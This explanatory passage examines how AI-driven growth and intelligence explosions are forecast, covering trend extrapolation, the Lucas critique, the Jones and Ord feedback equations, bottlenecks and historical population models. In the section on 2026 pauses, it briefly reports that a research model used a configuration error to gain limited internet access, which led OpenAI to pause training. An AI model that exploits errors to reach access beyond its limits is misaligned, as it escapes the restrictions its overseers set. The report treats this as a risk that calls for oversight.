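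Hanson compared Yudkowsky's case to an over-optimistic business plan. A founder examines many models of demand and finds that sales either stay small or explode. The founder then argues that a million-dollar investment is a bargain even if the chance of explosive growth is only 0.1%, because the profits would run to billions. Hanson replied that very few million-dollar investments have ever paid billions. The number of models with explosive growth therefore doesn't show how often such growth happens.

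Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that had proved themselves before humans existed. Hanson accepted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This concession means his rule can fail for the kind of event Yudkowsky had in mind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a direct test when Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's law if the computers of 1970 could already have run human-level researchers. Hanson pointed to his 1998 growth model, in which computers do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that the model assumed Moore's law and included no minds faster than human ones, and he asked how many new terms an economist could add to an equation before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson explained that simple economic models combine the number of workers with their hours,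 speed and training into a single quantity of labour, but he accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently. By then they were discussing which equation to use, and neither was defending a trend alone.

Hanson called his method an "outside view", which means judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its own details. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. Yudkowsky accepts the method for Christmas shopping, because one year is much like the next. For superintelligence, however, people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the great accelerations of economic growth, and a participant in an online discussion chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

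The Phillips curve shows the limit of Hanson's standard. Phillips had almost a century of data, but no government was trying to exploit the curve during that period. A long record supports an idea only under conditions like those in the record. Hanson was still right that Yudkowsky's alternative had hardly any record. Much as Hanson's standard would require, Yudkowsky proposed that future work express such theories as explicit curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that historical data could contradict some of them.

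### Armstrong's test

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a test he called counterfactual resiliency for trends that come without a causal explanation. The forecaster lists the data behind the forecast and the outcome it predicts, then uses what is known about how the world works to imagine plausible changes to history. The forecast is suspect if such a change would alter the outcome but not the data, or would alter the data, and therefore the forecast, but not the outcome.

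Armstrong's toy example is a historian who claims that Western domination of the world was bound to come four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. If a terrible epidemic had later struck Europe, Luther would still have published in 1517, but Western domination would not have followed. Or a critic like Luther might have appeared in 1217 and been ignored, with the rest of history much the same. The historian can reply that they were assuming printing presses and no catastrophes. But this reply adds causes to the claim, which other people can then check.

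Hanson's forecast uses the dates and growth rates of past economic eras to predict the next one, but these are a poor guide to when the necessary technology will arrive. A different climate could have delayed farming, and easier crops could have brought it forward. The same method would then have given a different date for the next transition, even if nothing about computers or brains had changed. Hanson expected that transition to come from software copies of human brains or from AI. If human brains had been much easier to preserve and scan, such copies might have come decades earlier, even with the same history of farming and industry.

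Armstrong found it much harder to think of events that would have broken Moore's law. He imagined Intel going bankrupt early, certain transistor designs not working, or nobody discovering photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips. It was not clear that any of these would have stopped the trend, because other companies and methods might have taken over.

Moore's law was likely to look sturdier in this test partly because it has about 25 doublings, while Hanson's pattern has about four transitions. But data points are stronger evidence when conditions have varied between them. Moore's law survived changes in hardware, in the uses of computers and in the societies that bought them, so many of the changes that Armstrong had to imagine have already happened. Chip makers also use the law as a plan, which may explain its steadiness. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted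 its research spending to keep up with it. If so, the trend will last only as long as companies can afford it.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to judge which changes to history are plausible. Armstrong treated the timing of farming as largely an accident. By one count, though, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a far longer period without it. Armstrong agreed that this would support Hanson's model, because it suggests the timing was less accidental than it looks.

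The time-horizon forecast is less reliable than Moore's law. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the forecast date moved by eight months, although no AI system had changed. The forecast also leaves out changes in policy. If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to ban any training run larger than today's, superintelligent AI could arrive later, but the date extrapolated from METR's existing measurements would stay the same.

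### Pauses, caps and slumps

AI companies interrupted their own work in 2026, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also resumed internal use of its frontier models that day, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause had also affected AI help with research.

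UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research runs continued, and he expected them to make up for part of the lost time.

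If all progress stopped for 11 days, a horizon that doubles every 89 days would fall an eighth of a doubling behind. A six-week stop would put it nearly half a doubling behind, leaving it 28% shorter on any later date than it would have been. But progress did not stop completely. Anthropic's researchers may have found better methods in the meantime, which would make the loss smaller. The delay may also hold up whatever the new model would have helped to invent, which would make the loss larger. A forecaster can't use METR's trend line to estimate these effects, because it has no term for training, staff or money.

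OpenAI's pause also shows why interruptions may become more common as AI advances. OpenAI stopped training because a model had got past its restrictions, and more capable models will have more ways to do that and to alarm governments.

To predict the effect of a cap or an investment slump, a forecaster needs to add causes to the fitted trend. One simple way is to assume that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows by a fixed factor. Genewein and colleagues give yearly gains in effective compute of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and threefold from algorithms. With those gains and a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows about 1.8-fold. Removing one or two of the gains slows the trend as follows.

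| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three gains continue | 11.25-fold | 89 days | 20 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 143 days | 33 months |
| A cap freezes computing power | 3-fold | 196 days | 45 months |

Lucas's critique applies to this table too. The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year under a cap, but a cap would change what companies do. They might move more researchers to algorithms, which would speed up those gains, or they might lack the computing power to test new ideas, which would slow them down.

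The same problem arises with a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Yet models with similar pretraining results can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses (a closely related measure) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also cites Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better training methods.

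A government that held perplexity constant to hold ability constant could therefore fail, as Lucas described, because the policy itself could change the relationship between the two. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down. They add that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly.

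Restraint in one country also changes the trend in others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American models and methods. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each release for another six months, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. A forecast that extended the Chinese trend on its own would miss this effect and show China catching up during an American slowdown. ChinaTalk also expects that an American company would fall behind less than people suppose if it gave up a large share of its computing power. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, losing half of it once sets a company back by less than four months, provided that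 growth then continues as before.

An investment slump might take years to show up in the trend. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day and the chip maker AMD lost 17.3%, as investors worried about restrictions on data centres. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) quotes Praveen Agrawal, the India head of the lender OakNorth, who expects capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028 but sees more risk for projects planned after that. A one-day fall is not a slump, and Agrawal is not an AI forecaster, but data centres do take years to build. If investors stopped paying for new ones, the horizon could keep doubling on schedule for some time, and forecasters would see no sign of the coming slowdown in the fitted line.

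### Why trends often survive

A trend can outlast its causes when new ones take over. Yudkowsky notes that the speed of single processors stopped rising regularly in 2004, while the number of transistors per square centimetre stayed on track. Similarly, AI time horizons stalled in 2023, but by 2025 GPT-5's horizon was about sixty times as long as GPT-4's. A forecaster with a convincing explanation for the stall might have predicted a long plateau instead. In 2023, a forecaster could have expected further growth without knowing that reinforcement learning would provide much of it.

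A forecaster who extends a trend doesn't have to name the next cause correctly, which is an advantage in a field where the methods change every few years. A causal model that omits the next important method can do worse than a straight line. The trend's advantage is greatest over short periods and when disturbances resemble earlier ones. The record since 2019 includes the stall of 2023, which was far larger than an 11-day pause, but it contains no lasting cap on computing power.

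Even the Phillips curve lasted longer than Lucas's argument might suggest. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, sharply changed its policy to bring down inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for the shifts one would expect from Lucas's argument. He found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but substantial evidence that the relation between short- and long-term interest rates had changed. An economist in 1979 who knew Lucas's argument had good reason to distrust both relations, but could easily have been wrong about which would break first.

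## How does an economic model of innovation produce accelerating growth?

Yudkowsky's argument that faster researchers would make faster progress did not specify how much extra research speeds up progress or how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In 1995, the American economist Charles Jones published a model of research-driven growth whose equation has a term for each. The model does not easily produce explosive growth as long as people do the research. If AI systems do it, the same equation can produce *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises with size and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

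### The Jones equation

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and larger groups are harder to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8 = 1.74). The exponent β is above zero because researchers find the easier ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at a lower percentage rate, which is a third lower if β is 0.6 and half as high if β is 1.

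With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore keeps falling, though it never reaches zero. Suppose β is 1 and technology starts growing at 10% a year. The researchers add the same absolute amount every year, so technology doubles in ten years, by which time it is growing at 5%. After ninety years it has reached ten times its starting level and grows at 1%.

Technology can grow steadily in this model if the number of researchers keeps rising. Its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of the research workforce, because at that rate A^β rises exactly as fast as L^λ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, a workforce growing by 2% a year produces technological growth of 1.6% a year. Jones suggested that technology had in turn allowed the population to grow. The economist Michael Kremer had already used this feedback in 1993 to model a million years of human history. It has weakened in rich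 countries, where people no longer have more children when they get richer.

### When AI supplies the researchers

An AI system that does research as well as a person changes what limits L. Following recent work by Tom Davidson and colleagues, Ord lets A stand for the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the AI workforce is

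L = CA

and doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, δ C^λ is just a number, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with

r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the *feedback exponent* r is above 1 and growth speeds up by itself. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 15% with every doubling. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 13%.

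Some authors use r for the ratio λ/β instead. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same ratio with different symbols. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If it is more than one, the gain in efficiency provides more than the next doubling of effort, so the process accelerates. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.5, so a reader who confuses them could expect a much faster explosion than the author does.

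Holding computing power constant isolates the acceleration that the feedback produces. AI progress can be very fast without that acceleration. If r is 0.8 because λ is 0.8 and β is 1, and companies keep increasing computing power by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, doubling four times for each doubling of computing power. If the companies stop adding chips, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

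The model also leaves out gains in the AI researchers' intelligence. A higher A means the same computing power can run more of them, each as able as before, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. That is reasonable if AI can do all the research, but if some of the work still needs people, progress could be slower than the model predicts.

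### Five years with three exponents

To see how much the exponent matters, let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r−1))

and for r = 1 it is the ordinary exponential e^t.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

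The exponent r determines what kind of growth the model predicts, while k only stretches or compresses the time axis. If k were half as large, the third column would reach infinity after ten years, but growth in the first column would still slow. When r is above 1, the model in this example reaches infinity after 1/(r − 1) years, which is five years for r = 1.2, ten for 1.1, twenty for 1.05 and a hundred for 1.01. A forecaster who knows k exactly but is unsure whether r is 1.01 or 1.2 therefore can't say whether the date is a hundred years away or five.

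The exponent r is hard to estimate from early data. After one year, the highest value in the table is only 23% above the lowest, and after six months the gap is 5%. Having to estimate k from the same data makes this harder. With r = 0.8 and k = 1.25, A is 3.05 after one year, the same as with r = 1.2 and k = 1. After four years, A is 32 with the first pair and 3,125 with the second. A forecaster could distinguish the two pairs by measuring A halfway through the first year, if the measurement was accurate to within a few per cent. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon was much wider, spanning a factor of four.

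As Ord remarks, probably no one working on these models believes in the infinity. Growth will depart from the model before the fifth year, so the model's usefulness depends on how far it stays accurate. If efficiency could rise a thousandfold before reaching a limit, the third column would still describe most of that rise much better than an exponential does.

### Investment as a second loop

Growth in output can also pay for more machines, whose output pays for still more. Erdil and Besiroglu combine this loop with the one through research. In their model of a whole economy in which AI can replace human workers, growth is hyperbolic if

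λ/β + (elasticity of output with respect to capital) > 1

They use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β for productivity in the American economy, which is far too low for research alone to cause an explosion. But growth can still explode if the sum of λ/β and the elasticity of output with respect to capital exceeds 1, which happens once that elasticity exceeds 0.68. If machines can do every job, doubling the number of machines should double output, which would make the elasticity 1. Any positive return to research would then be enough. Explosive economic growth therefore doesn't require an explosion in software, but it does require investors to build the machines, which takes time.

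### Nine free tasks out of ten

Charles Jones's 1995 equation treats research as a single kind of work. A real project requires people to choose a question, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and convince colleagues, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A *bottleneck* is an input that limits the whole output because the other inputs cannot replace it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, models production and research as combinations of many tasks in which the scarcest matter most.

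The harmonic mean is a simple case of their rule. To calculate it for ten tasks, divide ten by the sum of one over each task's output. If every task has an output of 1, total output is 10/10 = 1. Now suppose that AI makes nine of the tasks infinitely productive. Their terms in the sum drop to zero, but the tenth task still contributes 1, so total output rises only tenfold, to 10/1 = 10. If AI had made the nine tasks ten times as productive, total output would have risen only 5.3-fold.

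This limit assumes that effort on the tenth task stays the same. If ten researchers had each done one task, nine would be free to help with the last. If all nine were as good at it as the tenth, that task's output would also rise tenfold, and total output would rise a hundredfold. The formulas of Aghion and colleagues give this larger figure because they assume that workers are spread evenly over the remaining tasks. How close a real laboratory could come to this depends on whether, for example, its programmers could run experiments, and whether there is enough equipment for everyone.

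Improving AI speeds up research less and less when some research tasks still need people. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. That share falls as machines improve, because laboratories spend a growing part of their budgets on the people doing the remaining tasks. If tasks combine as a harmonic mean and machines can do 90% of them, machines take 90% of the budget when they do a task as cheaply as a person. When they are on average ten thousand times cheaper, they take about 8%, and another 1% improvement speeds up research by less than 0.1%.

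How strictly the tasks limit one another matters as much as how many of them AI can do. If total output equals that of the slowest task, unlimited output on nine of ten tasks would achieve nothing unless people moved to the tenth. If total output is the geometric mean, a large enough surplus of one input can always offset a shortage of another, so total output would become unlimited. The harmonic mean lies between the two, and there is some evidence for choosing it. Its elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input replaces another) is 0.5, and *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. That estimate may not hold for the tasks of an AI laboratory.

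### What bottlenecks do to the loop

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a one-time jump in the share of research tasks that AI can do makes ideas come faster for a while. Human researchers then become the bottleneck, and growth returns to its old long-run rate, with technology at a higher level. Growth stays higher permanently if AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If that fraction is 5% a year and the number of human researchers stays fixed, they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and under the harmonic mean their effective research effort grows by 10% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 2, technology then grows at a steady 5% a year, which is fast by historical standards but not explosive.

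An explosion requires AI to take over every research task. Research then depends on machines alone, and the stock of machines grows with output. Aghion and colleagues find that income becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1. They set λ to 1, so this is the same as the condition r > 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links" in research. For example, people still decide which hypothesis a computer should test.

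Some historical evidence supports this view. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had kept improving their machines but automated no further tasks. But their paper is preliminary and assumes strong bottlenecks from the start. It also relies on ChatGPT's account of which tasks firms automated in which year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

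With a geometric mean, the explosion comes much sooner, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can become infinite while people still do part of the work. Philip Trammell found a mistake in their published proof and supplied a correct one. Under their condition, machines need to do just over three quarters of the tasks in production and research if β is 3, a value at which ideas get harder about as quickly as the figure of 0.32 for the American economy suggests. With a harmonic mean, 99.9% would not be enough. Data from an economy with little automation might fit both rules about equally well.

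AI could also change β. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas become harder to find. The first is that human researchers need ever more years to learn what is already known. An AI system that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. The second is that the easy discoveries have already been made. In their account, AI would make researchers better at finding discoveries but would not increase the number left to find. Measurements of β from human research include both effects. A forecaster who applies them to AI makes the kind of mistake Lucas warned about, by using a parameter estimated from human behaviour to forecast what machines will do.

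An intelligence explosion need not cause explosive economic growth. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that improves its own cognitive abilities without limit while physical work remains essential. Output rises only modestly at first, and explodes only if the system also finds ways to improve physical work without limit. The laws of nature may prevent that. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but thermodynamics leaves power plants little room to become more efficient.

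### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^r offers forecasters a narrow choice. Growth is slower than exponential, exactly exponential, or on its way to infinity. Ord's main criticism is that many other kinds of growth outrun every exponential and yet remain finite at every date. His simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2.72, it reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and over 500 million after three, but it is still finite after a thousand years.

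The difference is how fast the doubling time shrinks. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, as they do in Yudkowsky's example of engineers running on their own chips, where the total is 36 months. With A log A, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a year and the hundredth about a hundredth of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. In general, the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of dA/f(A) over all levels of A, where f(A) is the speed of growth at each level. A mathematical *singularity* exists only if this sum is finite.

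Ord thinks A log A could arise if, for example, A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that this case alone would be of minor importance, since duplicated work or a shortage of ideas could easily push growth below A log A, and his stronger argument concerns time.

### The time round the loop

In a differential equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But researchers have to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can improve anything. Ord calls the time for one round of this the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

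Suppose each round takes exactly one year. In the worked example with r = 1.2, A then increases by A^1.2 once a year, going from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and, after five years, 76. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after five years. With yearly rounds, A would stay finite even if the feedback were stronger, because only five rounds fit into five years and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for rounds of a month or a minute, as long as they can't shrink below some minimum length.

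A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if the rounds take one year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time is infinite. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the total time for all rounds is finite and A rises without limit. The gain per round can shrink, as long as the total gain is still infinite.

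He illustrates this with two cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and only adds 1/n to A. Only the second is singular. But a forecaster who knows only whether a process is singular knows little about how much growth people would live through. Starting from 1, the first process passes 10^600 in just over two years. The second reaches its singularity after about a century, but has gained only about 225 units after ninety years.

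Ord expects the rounds to reach a minimum length, because developing a successor to today's best chip-making machines takes decades and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system might improve the software around it in seconds, but such improvements are only a small part of AI research and would soon run out. If each round multiplies A by a constant factor, he expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a fast exponential when they stop shrinking, and level off as A nears a limit. With a gain of 50% per round, cutting the rounds from a year to a month would raise growth from 1.5-fold a year to 130-fold.

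A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it looks. Suppose a measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Its doubling time is shrinking, but if the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in a year and remains finite at every future date. Likewise, a shortening doubling time on METR's chart could reflect larger gains per round, even if the rounds don't get shorter.

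Ord doesn't argue that any of this makes AI research safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Conclusions that come with the equation

A forecaster who writes dA/dt = kA^r has already decided that growth which speeds up by itself must end in infinity. The data then serve only to estimate r. The equation also rules out a ceiling, since with any positive k, A eventually passes every level. Small changes to these assumptions give very different forecasts from the same k, r and starting value:

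| Equation with r = 1.2 and k = 1 | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.05 | 3,125 | infinite |
| Immediate feedback, with a ceiling at 1,000 | 3.04 | about 670 | about 990 |
| One round of feedback a year | 2 | 26 | 76 |

Nobody could detect the ceiling in the first year's data. The yearly rounds give a lower value after one year, but fitting k to the data could hide much of that difference. Forecasters have to choose between the equations using other evidence, such as how long it takes to train a new model or how far current software is from the best possible.

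The unit of measurement can also determine the conclusion. A quantity that grows exponentially has r = 1, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, which has r = 0. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because the ratings express those odds on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency has a natural unit, the computing power needed for a given amount of work. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for intelligence, so a forecaster can make its growth look faster or slower by choosing another scale.

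Taking logarithms can't turn a true singularity into ordinary growth, because the logarithm of something that reaches infinity also reaches infinity, but other changes of scale can. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's suite, its horizon would be infinite, even if its success rate had only risen from 98% to 100%. The system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have an original idea, and so fall well short of superintelligence.

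Ord thinks that measuring r above 1 over some range of A would be evidence for an explosion but could not confirm one, because slower growth at higher levels could still prevent it. A value below 1 could not rule one out either. Erdil and Besiroglu are similarly cautious about the economy as a whole. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure because it extends economic models beyond the conditions they have been tested in. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Forecasters could then see whether generations were getting shorter, which the capability curve alone doesn't show.

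## Does the long record of human growth support the model?

Economists who expect AI to cause explosive growth often argue that growth has accelerated in this way before. For thousands of years, each doubling of the human population seems to have taken less time than the last, as in hyperbolic growth. The feedback may also have resembled the one proposed for AI, with more people finding more ideas and better ideas making it possible to feed more people. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, so a theory of long-run growth has to explain both the acceleration and its end.

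### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the birth of Christ and 1958, and fitted the curve

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020).

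Because the exponent is close to one, each doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the population was due to double in 34 years, then again in another 17, and then again in another 8.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% a year |
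| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% a year |

World population stayed ahead of the forecast for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. But the population growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Comparing only the forecast and actual totals for 1990 would not have revealed a problem.

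Population growth stopped following the curve because couples had fewer children as countries became richer, a change that demographers call the *demographic transition*. Growth of 14% a year was impossible in any case, because it would take at least 14 births a year for every 100 people, or more than one for every four women and girls of any age.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to stir up the debate about population control, and they calculated that halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, would stop the growth. They had also tested their curve on the past. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They argued that their own forecast extended the record by only 4%. That was true of the number of years, but the forecast also had the population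 rising from its recorded level to infinity.

They attributed the acceleration to communication. Animals that can't communicate compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, whereas people can form coalitions and work together against nature. This explanation is plausible but vague, because it leaves out what a coalition produces and what might stop it from producing ever more people.

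### Kremer's inventors

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) replaces the coalitions with inventors. In his simplest model, land is fixed and output per person is A/p^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, p is the population and 1 − α is the elasticity of output with respect to land. Better technology raises output per person until population growth brings income back to the level where births and deaths balance, as Thomas Malthus had argued. If the elasticity is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

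Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same whether ten farmers use it or ten million, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate gp, and therefore

growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × p

The feedback exponent r is then 2, almost exactly the value that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted. Kremer also considered the case where ideas become harder to find, so that each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If land's elasticity is one third, the growth rate then rises with p^(2/3), so r drops to 1.67 and growth is still hyperbolic.

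Kremer compared the model with population estimates that go back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. In 1750 the world had 720 million people and the population was growing by 0.45% a year. In 1950 it had 3.5 times as many people and was growing four times as fast. Kremer found a strong relation between population size and growth rate across the whole record, and again in three other sets of estimates. The relation was weaker around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and in the early seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China.

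The simple model also leads to an infinite population. In a fuller version, Kremer took into account that people can't multiply instantly. Once technology improves faster than the population can catch up, incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. The technological progress that speeds up population growth therefore eventually slows it down. Von Foerster's curve didn't include this effect of income on births, so it could not produce a slowdown. But Kremer was writing 25 years after the growth rate peaked, so he already knew that his model had to explain one.

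### The regions that the sea cut off

Many things rose along with population over ten thousand years, so the rise is weak evidence for any one cause. One of Kremer's tests compared regions instead. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between several regions. If more people find more ideas, the regions with the most land, and therefore the most people initially, should have advanced fastest.

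The next table has Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. He calculated the predictions in the last column by choosing the research productivity that fits the Old World and applying it to the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
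| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers with tools that the Tasmanians lacked. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the probability falls to one in 120.

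The model gets the order right, but it predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. Kremer could raise the prediction to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger world population in 10,000 BC and treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region. Large regions may also have had other advantages. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which might explain Australia's position even if the number of inventors had no effect. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Still, this test doesn't depend on fitting a curve to ancient population figures, and it is some of the best evidence for Kremer's mechanism.

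### Twenty alternative histories

Roodman studied gross world product instead of population because he considers output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether AI could transform the economy. His series starts in 10,000 BC, when he estimates that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, with all figures adjusted for inflation.

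He illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. In each generation, investment adds as many units to every input as the economy produces. The inputs grow from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and output grows from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Output is multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

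For the real economy, Roodman used the equation

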